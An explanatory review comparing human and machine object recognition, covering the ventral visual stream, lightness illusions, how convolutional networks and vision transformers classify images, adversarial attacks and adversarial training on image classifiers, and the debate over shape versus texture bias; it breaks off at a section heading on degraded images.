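# Human and machine vision compared: what cognitive science can contribute to robust AI

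## How people and networks recognise objects, and what robustness means

Object recognition is the ability to name what is in view, such as a dog, a kettle or a lorry. Adults do this in a fraction of a second, even in fog, at dusk, from odd angles and with line drawings. Since 2012 computers have also done it well, using deep neural networks, which are programs that learn the task from large collections of pictures. The best networks are very accurate on clear photographs. But noise, blur and bad weather reduce the accuracy of networks trained only on clear photographs far more than they reduce people's accuracy, and a change that people barely notice can turn a network's right answer into a wrong one.

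Robustness is how well a system keeps its accuracy when its input changes. A system can be robust to blur but fail under another kind of change, so we always need to specify what it is robust to. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied how human vision copes with poor input, and over roughly the last decade some of them have applied the same methods to networks. Whether this work helps make machines more robust depends largely on how people and networks each get from an image to a name.

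### From the eye to the name of an object

The cornea and lens focus light into an image on the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. Unlike the pixels of a camera sensor, these cells are not evenly spaced. Cones, the cells for colour and fine detail, are packed most tightly in a small central region called the fovea. Towards the edges of the retina, cones thin out and more receptors share each output cell (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020, *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*). The fovea covers 1% or less of the retina but accounts for half of visual cortex, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*. At 20 degrees from the centre of gaze, about the span of an outstretched hand at arm's length, the eye resolves a tenth of the detail it resolves at the centre, according to *Exogeneous Spatial Cueing beyond the Near Periphery*.

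Peripheral vision is blurrier than central vision, and it is also subject to what vision scientists call crowding. Objects near one another interfere, so a letter that is easy to read alone becomes unreadable between two others. Stewart and colleagues describe what remains as texture-like, meaning that the viewer has a fair idea of a region's overall statistics but little access to the individual things in it. People make up for this by moving their eyes. In natural viewing they make a quick jump, called a saccade, every 200 to 250 milliseconds, bringing a new part of the scene onto the fovea.

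Signals travel from the eye through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. Neurons there respond best to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle. The signals then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes responses in IT that depend on which object is present and change little with its position, size, pose or background. This whole pathway is called the ventral stream. Damage to its later parts can leave a monkey or a person able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart.

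The hard part of object recognition is tolerance to changes in how an object appears. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, point out that almost every encounter with a car produces a new pattern on the retina, because the distance, angle, light and surroundings have changed. They describe the problem geometrically, treating the activity of all the retinal cells at one moment as a single point in a space with one dimension per cell. The possible views of one car form a curved surface in that space. The views of every other object form surfaces of their own, all crumpled together like sheets of paper in a ball, so no flat boundary separates the car from the rest. Each stage of the ventral stream flattens the surfaces and pulls them apart a little, until in IT a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, followed by a threshold, is enough to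 tell car from not-car. The stages put the information about the car into a form that a simple readout can use, without adding to it.

People can respond to a picture about 350 ms after it appears, and monkeys after about 250 ms. After subtracting the time it takes to move a hand, DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that seeing the object takes less than 200 ms. They use the term "core object recognition" for recognition at this speed without any hint about what will appear or where, and they attribute it largely to a single forward sweep through the ventral stream.

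But every forward connection in the ventral stream is accompanied by at least one that runs backwards or sideways, and *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* uses this to argue against purely forward models. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) measured the timing of forward and feedback signals in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people looking at 24 everyday objects, and trained a classifier to identify the object from the recordings. The classifier began to succeed about 70 ms after the picture appeared. Feedback began to alter the signal at around 100 ms and altered it most at around 200 ms. Feedback seems to matter most when the forward signal is ambiguous. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that the forward sweep is not enough to recognise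 objects partly hidden behind others.

### Seeing as interpretation

The image on the retina never fully determines what is out there, and a half-hidden object is an extreme case of this. The visual system therefore has to add assumptions. It groups elements that are close together, alike or in line with one another, and it uses context. It also keeps an object's apparent properties constant as its image changes, so a plate looks round from the side and snow looks white at dusk.

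The visual system cannot judge the brightness of a surface without making assumptions. The light that reaches the eye from a patch of wall (its luminance) is the product of the light falling on the wall and the share of it that the paint reflects. The eye receives only this product, from which the visual system must estimate the share reflected. Blakeslee and McCourt (2015), in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms*, call this an inverse problem and say researchers generally agree that the visual system must compare different regions of the image to solve it.

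Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published the best-known demonstration in 1995. His picture shows a checkerboard partly in the shadow of a cylinder. The letter A marks a dark square in full light, and B marks a light square in the shadow. B looks much lighter than A, but the two are exactly the same grey on the page, as anyone can confirm by covering the rest of the picture.

Suppose, for illustration, that light squares reflect 60% of the light and dark squares 30%, and that 100 units of light fall on the open board and 50 on the shadowed part. Square A sends 0.3 × 100 = 30 units to the eye, and square B sends 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, so a light meter would give the same reading for both. But A's neighbours are light squares in full light, which send 60 units, while B's are dark squares in shadow, which send 15. A is therefore half as bright as its surroundings, and B is twice as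 bright. Adelson, of the MIT Perceptual Science Group, describes the use of this local contrast as one of the visual system's tricks. A square lighter than its neighbours is probably a light square, whether or not it is in shadow. Another trick is to use edges. Shadows often have soft edges and painted squares have sharp ones, so a gradual change in brightness suggests a change of lighting and an abrupt one suggests a change of paint.

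Grouping offers a somewhat different explanation of the same percept. Bressan's *The Place of White in a World of Grays* proposes that grouping principles divide a scene into frameworks. In this account, the visual system compares each region with both the highest luminance in every framework it belongs to and the region's surround, and the final shade is a weighted average of the results. If we consider only the comparison with the highest luminance, B, at 30 units, is the brightest square in the shadow, which pushes it towards white, but half as bright as the brightest square on the whole board, which pushes it towards grey, so its average falls in between. A is half as bright as the brightest square in both comparisons, so it stays grey and looks darker than B.

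On any of these accounts, it would be odd to call the illusion a failure. Bach, in *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, remarks that a viewer who has to say which square is brighter sensibly judges the material, and judges it correctly. The same computation makes vision robust to changes in lighting, and the illusion comes from a picture designed to expose it. Adelson, in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, observes that a grey surface can look grey in both sunshine and shade, even when it sends far more light to the eye in sunshine.

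### How a network turns pixels into a label

A network receives an image as a table of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe a network as a very large collection of simple units with connections of variable strength, called weights. The units only loosely resemble real neurons, and Wichmann and Geirhos advise taking the word "neural" with more than a grain of salt.

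A convolutional network processes the table of pixel values with filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three, that slide across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products, so a filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large number wherever it meets a vertical edge. The network sets negative results to zero, often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (a step called pooling), and passes the resulting maps to the next layer, whose filters combine edges into corners, then into patterns and parts. The last layer computes one score, or logit, for each possible label, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers modelled this sequence of filtering, setting negative values to zero and pooling on the forward path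 of the primate visual system. An ordinary convolutional network has no feedback or eye movements, and its resolution is the same across the whole image.

A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, which gives 196 patches for the photograph above. It turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called self-attention recomputes each patch's list as a weighted mix of the lists of all the patches, with weights that depend on how the contents of the patches relate. A transformer can therefore relate the two ends of a picture in its first layer, while a convolutional filter in an early layer covers only a few neighbouring pixels.

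Both kinds of network usually learn from labelled images. Training begins with random weights. The network processes an image, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output was (commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label), and the training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps many millions of times. AlexNet, the convolutional network that brought this method to prominence in 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, taken from ImageNet, a collection that is still the standard test. Wichmann and Geirhos give AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner of the same competition.

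CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed set of classes. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million pictures from the internet and their captions. Training moves the image network's output for a picture closer to the text network's output for the matching caption and further from its outputs for other captions. To classify a new picture, a user supplies candidate sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the sentence whose output is closest to the picture's. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, combine an image network of this sort with a large language model.

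A child learns from very different material, most of it unlabelled. Successive views of an object follow each other closely in time, and DiCarlo and colleagues cite evidence that the ventral stream uses this timing to learn which views show the same object. The child also often sees things through rain, in dim light or out of focus, while photographs in a training set are mostly sharp and well lit.

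Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, tested how much of human robustness to noise such experience might explain. Twenty people and six convolutional networks sorted pictures with heavy pixel noise into 16 categories, before and after practice on the same 800 noisy images. Before practice, the networks needed much clearer pictures than the people did. After practice, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

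In a second, more telling experiment, people who practised on noisy pictures of animals improved on new pictures of animals but not on vehicles or furniture, which suggests that they had nothing left to learn about noise in general. Ordinary networks improved on all of them. When Jang and Tong gave the networks prior training with enough moderate noise to match the people's starting level, the networks also improved only on the kind of object they had practised on. This fits the idea that people become robust to noise by encountering it in everyday life. It does not rule out a contribution from the brain's wiring, because the study used only one kind of noise and could not separate the effects of wiring from those of the adult volunteers' decades of visual experience.

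### Average damage and worst-case damage

Noise is one of many corruptions, which are untargeted degradations of an image such as blur, fog or heavy compression. A related test uses out-of-distribution images, which are of a kind absent from the training data, such as sketches or silhouettes for a network trained on photographs. In both tests, the experimenter chooses the change without using information about the network, and the score is an average over many images.

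Adversarial examples are another matter. Here somebody computes the change from the network's own responses so as to do the most harm. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition on the right limits the size of the change. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single number in the table, and ε (epsilon) is the budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks rescale this range to 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet, therefore lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value up or down by at most four steps, or 1.6% of the range. For example, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 124 to 132.

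Such small changes can have a large effect because the attacker changes every number at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that changing any one of the 150,528 numbers by one unit changes the loss by 0.001. If the attacker moves each number by 4/255, or about 0.0157, in the direction that raises the loss, the total increase is 150,528 × 0.0157 × 0.001, or about 2.4. With the logarithmic loss, that reduces the probability on the correct label from 90% to about 8.5%. Random noise of the same size moves about half the numbers in the direction that raises the loss and the rest in the direction that lowers it. The effects nearly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.006, some 390 times smaller. Real networks are not this linear, but the arithmetic shows how a network can classify an image correctly despite visible noise and still fail after an alteration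 that nobody would notice.

Measurements also show that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel attacked 144 networks and compared the results with their scores on "engineering" benchmarks, which include accuracy on noise, blur, weather, sketches and silhouettes. The average engineering score explained 19% of the differences in adversarial robustness at a tiny attack budget of 0.25/255, and only 2% at 1/255. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard for robust models, accordingly scores corruptions and attacks as separate tasks.

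### Attacks, adversarial training and false security

Attackers usually solve the maximisation by following the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the image, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that number changes. The fast gradient sign method takes one full-size step in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

new x = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L) ].

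Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, α is the step length, and Π moves any number outside the budget back to the budget's limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the standard defence around the same procedure. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after the attacker has done its worst:

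minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximum represents the attack, and the outer minimum represents the training. The training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true inner maximum. To test it, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which is good evidence, though not proof, that there was no much stronger attack of this type nearby. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks.

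An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. By July 2026, the strongest model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. The survey's 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 46.69% under attack at 4/255 and 73.12% on clean images. Their clean-image average was about 8.5 points below that of ordinary networks of the same design, so users get less accurate results even when no one attacks.

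Part of the gap to 100% may be impossible to close. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people also misclassified many of the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the best network of the time. Limiting the change to each pixel value is a crude way to ensure that a picture looks the same to a person, and on a very small picture, a limit of 8/255 sometimes lets the attacker change what the picture shows.

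A reported figure can also overstate robustness. Some defences cause gradient masking, which means they hide the gradient that an attack follows, so the attack makes little progress even though the network is as weak as before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several ways this happens. Some defences introduce operations whose gradient doesn't help the attack. Others add randomness to the network or the input, which makes the gradient random too, or chain so many computations together that the gradient explodes or vanishes.

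*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example in which PGD fails even though the network has no special defence. If a network with two labels scores the right one 200 points above the wrong one, the probability on the right label is so near to one that the computer rounds it to exactly one. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 leaves every decision the same, but the probability falls to 88% and the gradient returns. Croce and Hein tested rescaling on a published CIFAR-10 model. In the original model, the gradient vanished for almost every number in the image and PGD was ineffective. After rescaling, PGD gave a much lower and truer figure for the model's accuracy under attack.

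Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores does not affect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 modifications of the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not protect a model from it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, accuracy fell below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%.

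The correction still matters for adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes an ImageNet model that scored 48.4% against 100 steps of PGD but 42.4% against AutoAttack, on the same thousand images and with the same budget of 4/255. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and any robust accuracy covers only the attacks that have been tried.

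### Putting the same question to a person

Experiments on people use the methods of psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception by controlling a stimulus exactly and recording a simple response. In a typical recognition trial, the volunteer looks at a small cross in the middle of a screen. A picture replaces the cross for 200 ms, followed by a patch of meaningless pattern called a mask. The volunteer then picks a category from a menu, often of 16. After several hundred trials at different levels of noise or blur, the experimenter can plot accuracy against the strength of the degradation.

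Because the choice is forced, nobody can decline to answer. This makes cautious and bold volunteers comparable and gives guessing a known success rate of one in 16, or 6.25%. A network can choose from the same 16 categories once the experimenter has mapped its 1,000 labels onto them. The short exposure gives viewers time for only about one fixation, so they, like an ordinary network, cannot look around the picture.

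Without the mask, the visual cortex would stay active after the picture disappears, and feedback would keep processing the image. Xie and colleagues showed a mask after the picture, with a gap of either 17 ms or 600 ms. The early mask disrupts feedback but leaves the forward sweep intact. Volunteers choosing between two answers were right 79% of the time with the early mask and 87.5% with the late one. The recordings also suggest that feedback starts at around 100 ms. The standard trial shows a picture for 200 ms, which leaves time for some feedback, so human scores from such trials do not reflect forward processing alone.

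### What cognitive science could contribute

Psychologists can use trials of this kind to measure the gap between people and networks, but comparing accuracies is not enough. Two observers can both score 80% and fail on entirely different images, so researchers also measure error consistency, which is how much more often two observers err on the same images than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Researchers also need to guard against gaps caused by the test itself, such as when the people and the network had different answers to choose from.

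Psychology can also help explain the gap between human and machine vision. To test whether networks rely on surface texture where people rely on outline, an experimenter can build images in which the texture and outline belong to different objects. Among the network's decisions that match either one, the share that match the outline is its shape bias. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between a network as a tool, which only has to work, and a network as a model of human vision, which should make human errors and help scientists understand them. They judged networks to be excellent tools and promising but not yet adequate models. Their inadequacy as models may matter to an engineer only if the differences from human vision also make networks fragile.

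If they are, knowledge of human vision could supply remedies: network designs that borrow from the retina or the cortex, training images that follow a child's visual development, or human judgements used as training data. All of these assume that a network that resembles people more will also fail less. Across the 144 networks of Hoak and colleagues, the average score for human-like behaviour explained 6% of the differences in adversarial robustness at the smallest attack budget and practically none at the largest. Individual benchmarks were much better predictors than the average, some positively and some negatively correlated with robustness. The strongest included tests of how a network handles texture and of whether it can still name an object after its overall shape has been broken up.

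## Shape and texture: the cue-conflict and silhouette experiments

Since at least 2018, researchers have compared how people and neural networks use shape and texture. In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, both cues indicate the same animal, so a network that labels it "elephant" could have used the outline, the wrinkled grey skin or both. To find out which it used, experimenters have to separate the cues, and different ways of separating them measure somewhat different things.

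### Silhouettes with the wrong surface

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the surface of something else. One was a teapot with a golf ball's dimples, and another was a camel with a zebra's stripes. They gave the pictures to VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In pilot studies, people readily named all 40 shapes. The network's first choice matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. For the other 31 it matched neither, and on average the correct shape came 209th in the network's ranking of its 1,000 classes.

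The network did better with man-made objects than with animals, giving the correct shape an average probability of 17.9%, against 1.75% for animals. It recognised a trombone and an abacus almost as confidently as it would in a photograph.

A network that misclassifies such a picture may still have information about shape that the texture outweighed. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. To get round it, they removed the misleading texture and tested networks on glass figurines, outline drawings and plain black silhouettes. The networks could not classify the figurines or the outlines, but they classified some of the silhouettes correctly.

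In their last experiment, Baker and colleagues rearranged silhouettes to destroy the overall shape but keep its local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Baker and colleagues then changed the contour in many small places but left the overall shape intact. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks use short stretches of edge and have no access to the shape of the whole object. They had tested only VGG-19 and AlexNet, both old designs now, so the conclusion needed checking on newer ones.

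### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and their colleagues published the better-known version of this experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They made cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, using style transfer, which combines the layout of one image with the surface of another. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until two conditions hold. The responses in a network's deeper layers, which reflect where things are, must resemble the responses to a photograph of a cat. The correlations between different filters' responses, which reflect texture, must resemble those for a photograph of elephant skin.

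Other pictures in the set showed a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people labelled the pictures by shape almost every time, while four networks tended to label them by texture.

The experiment gave the field a widely used score, shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions).

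Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images. Its answer matches the shape on 300, the texture on 600, and neither on 100. Its shape bias is 300 ÷ 900, or 33%.

Geirhos and colleagues then tried to increase shape bias through training. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and kept the original labels. A dog might now have the brushwork of a seascape, so a network had to use something other than texture to predict the label. Training on these images raised the shape bias of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, from 22% to 81%. Networks trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs also became more robust to image corruptions. These results made shape bias look like a practical target for engineers as well as a measure of how closely networks resemble people.

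### How the score can mislead

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If the network in the example above changed to answer with the shape on 300 images, the texture on only 100, and something else on 600, its shape bias would rise from 33% to 75%. Yet it would recognise no more shapes than before and would give six times as many answers that fit neither cue. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, make the general objection that the score rises both when a network gets better at shape and when it gets worse at texture.

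This happens with real data too. In the silhouette experiment, VGG-19's first choice matched the shape on five pictures and the texture on four, which would give it a shape bias of 56%, although it matched neither cue on more than three quarters of the pictures.

The newer *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used cue-conflict images made from 3D computer models. When the images had no shading to show depth, five leading networks correctly identified the shape on 35% of trials and the texture on 27%, also a shape bias of about 56%. People correctly identified the shape on 87% of trials.

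The experimenters made the task easier for people in one way, by telling them which cue to report. But people's 87% accuracy is well above the roughly 61% of trials on which the networks were right about either cue, so the instructions can't explain the whole gap. When asked for the texture instead, people were right on 56% of trials, about twice the networks' rate. People can therefore see the texture and name either cue, even though they have a strong bias toward shape on cue-conflict images when nobody tells them which cue to report.

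### Parts and their arrangement

A network that classifies images by shape may still use only part of the shape. For example, it could identify a cat from one pointed ear. Psychologists call the arrangement of the parts into a whole "configural shape". To test whether a network uses it, researchers change the arrangement while keeping the parts the same.

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested people and deep networks on altered animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half left to right and rejoined the halves to make "Frankenstein" animals. A Frankenstein bear still has a bear's head and legs, but the legs face the wrong way. The change reduced people's accuracy but left the networks' accuracy largely unchanged. In York University's announcement of the study (2022),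 Elder warned that the shortcuts deep networks take could be dangerous in real-world uses of AI.

Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

Their own test uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. To make a pair, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. At each step, the model estimates what to remove to make one order look like a wolf and what to remove to make the other look like an elephant, then combines the two estimates. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, a network that only tallies local features cannot tell them apart.

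A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%. Weakening a network's response to texture cannot raise this score.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and their scores varied widely. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, scored 77.78%, although its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was slightly lower (74.96% against 76.35%). The best models, which came close to people, were all transformers trained either on images with text or, like the DINOv2 family, on unlabelled images. BagNet, a network that sees only small regions of an image, scored near chance, which rules out the possibility that clues at the seams between tiles revealed the answer.

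A further experiment restricted which patches one DINOv2 model's self-attention could compare, to find out how the model recognised configurations of parts. The configural shape score dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on neighbours one or two patches away, most of all when the restriction applied to the middle layers. Cutting off the neighbours and keeping the distant patches made little difference. The model was therefore relating widely separated parts of the picture, as recognising a configuration requires.

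These findings refute the 2018 conclusion about networks in general, though they fit it well for the networks that Baker and colleagues tested. They also show that shape bias is a weak guide to how networks handle configural shape. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in the configural score. Stylised training, adversarial training, and a method that silences all but the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias a great deal but barely raised the configural score. The anagrams are a narrow test, with nine categories painted in a single style, but the dissociation appeared with all three methods.

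Contours offer another way to test whether a network puts parts together. People group aligned dashes into a single line, which is how they can read a sketchy drawing. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (2026), Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues broke up the outlines of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, and showed the fragments to 50 people and 1,038 networks. People were accurate even when few fragments remained. Most networks did little better than chance, and only those trained on billions of images came near human performance.

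Doshi (2025) also found that ordinary convolutional networks trained to recognise objects do not join up contours as people do, but can learn to with some further training on the task. The architecture evidently permits it, but training a network to sort photographs into categories does little to encourage it.

### Two hundred networks and a cat made of crosses

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the broadest silhouette study so far, in the journal *iScience*. They started from 240 images in 48 everyday categories, such as cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, and systematically changed the overall shapes, inner parts and textures. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, some versions were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a patch of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind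 filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which preserved the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

Kato and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training method. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever the overall silhouette was the only cue. Those trained on images and text together had a more human-like pattern of accuracy overall than ordinary image networks, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. Kato concludes in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) that today's models are not fully human-like, despite training on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people.

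In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People could still easily name the cat or the butterfly. Most of the networks failed completely, and their answers included "crossword", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode".

The silhouettes are better evidence than the crosses, although the crosses make a striking demonstration. All four of those answers are ImageNet classes, and a sheet of little crosses does look something like a crossword, so the crosses gave the networks a rival answer, as elephant skin does in a cue-conflict image. A solid black silhouette has no rival texture, and the networks still fell short.

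The result for networks trained with text is harder to reconcile with the visual anagrams, where such models did best. An anagram keeps all the local detail but rearranges it, while a silhouette removes everything inside the outline. A network could therefore be good at relating an ear to a tail and still be poor at recognising an animal that has no visible ear, eye or fur. The current systems described in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) did recognise a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette, though these were among the easy items in a set of harder visual tests.

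### Shape in three dimensions

All of these experiments use flat pictures, and most of the networks learned from unrelated single photographs. People, however, see an object from many sides as they move around it. Networks trained on many views of an object have matched people's accuracy at judging 3D shape, which suggests that some of the gap between people and networks comes from the training data.

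Networks can match human accuracy while using a different method. Fu, Kellman and Lu studied point clouds, which are sets of dots scattered over the surface of a 3D object, with no colour or texture. Networks recognise objects from these dots about as well as people do, but Fu and colleagues suspected that the networks were relying on the local geometry of small groups of dots, such as a curve or a corner, and had only a limited representation of the whole object. Baker and colleagues drew the same distinction between local and whole-object shape for silhouettes, and removing texture does not show which one a network uses.

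### Are networks biased towards texture at all?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding that began much of this work. They identify three flaws in the original cue-conflict test. The "texture" in the images often included recognisable pieces of shape, such as parts of a chair's outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

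They removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. The experiment used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people, who chose from a list of written names. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They suppressed overall shape by cutting each picture into nine tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by shuffling 36 smaller tiles.

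| What was suppressed | Accuracy kept by an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Texture | 80% |
| Overall shape (nine tiles) | 83% |
| Local shape (36 tiles) | 28% |

The 36-tile shuffle hurt ResNet-50 far more than smoothing the texture did, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. People kept 76% of their accuracy under the same shuffle. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Much of ResNet-50's weakness under the shuffle therefore came from the older style of training.

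The comparison between the cues is uneven. When Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on ImageNet photographs, a filter with almost the same settings left about 52% of the texture by their measure, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left only 18% of the shape. A network will naturally suffer more from losing over four fifths of the shape than from losing about half of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, because both saw the same altered pictures.

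The disagreement is also partly about terminology. When a network depends on small patches of an image, Doshi and colleagues say it uses local texture, while Burgert and colleagues would call much of the same information local shape. Both sets of experiments found that the older networks make little use of overall shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the nine-tile shuffle, which is close to what Baker and colleagues would have predicted.

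### Does a stronger shape bias make a network more robust?

The main evidence that shape bias improves robustness comes from stylised training, which increased both shape bias and robustness to corruptions. Stylised training makes texture useless for predicting the label, but it also shows the network many pictures with unusual fine detail. Exposure to that detail could by itself make the network robust to noise, much as training on noisy images did in Jang and Tong's experiment. Burgert and colleagues cite work suggesting that stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias, and other work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network performed on new kinds of image. Blurring the training images also raises shape bias, and there too any gain in robustness might come from the altered images rather than from the shape bias.

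With adversarial training, shape bias may be a result of robustness rather than its cause. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias rose with the attack budget used in training. Nobody had trained those networks to use shape, so their greater reliance on it was a by-product. It may have arisen because an attacker with a small budget can alter fine texture more easily than a large outline.

The evidence linking configural shape perception to robustness is somewhat stronger than the evidence for shape bias. Across the models that Doshi and colleagues tested, those with higher configural scores were also more robust to noise and less dependent on the background. But the highest-scoring models had also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and a large, varied training set could improve both configural perception and robustness without one causing the other. To separate these explanations,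 researchers would have to raise a network's configural score without changing its training images.

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, came closer to this by changing the loss rather than the training set. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption. One version was trained to respond similarly to each image and a blurred copy of it, on the theory that blurring removes texture and keeps shape. The other was trained to give similar internal responses to all images of the same class. The first raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 68.33% to 68.60%, and the second to 69.13%.

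These gains are tiny, and the larger one is not really a gain in robustness. The second version improved by 1.37 points on clean images but only 0.80 on corrupted ones, so corruptions now reduce its accuracy slightly more than before. The first version gained 1.9 points on blurred images and lost 1.9 on noisy ones, as one would expect if it had only learned to tolerate blur, the one change its training had taught it to ignore. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, so we don't know whether their training changed it.

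## Degraded images: do networks make the same mistakes as people?

Silhouettes remove cues, and cue-conflict images set them against each other. Noise, blur and low contrast make all the cues harder to see, so both people and networks begin to make mistakes. Researchers can count these mistakes to measure robustness and check whether people and networks make them on the same images. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

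### The model-vs-human benchmark

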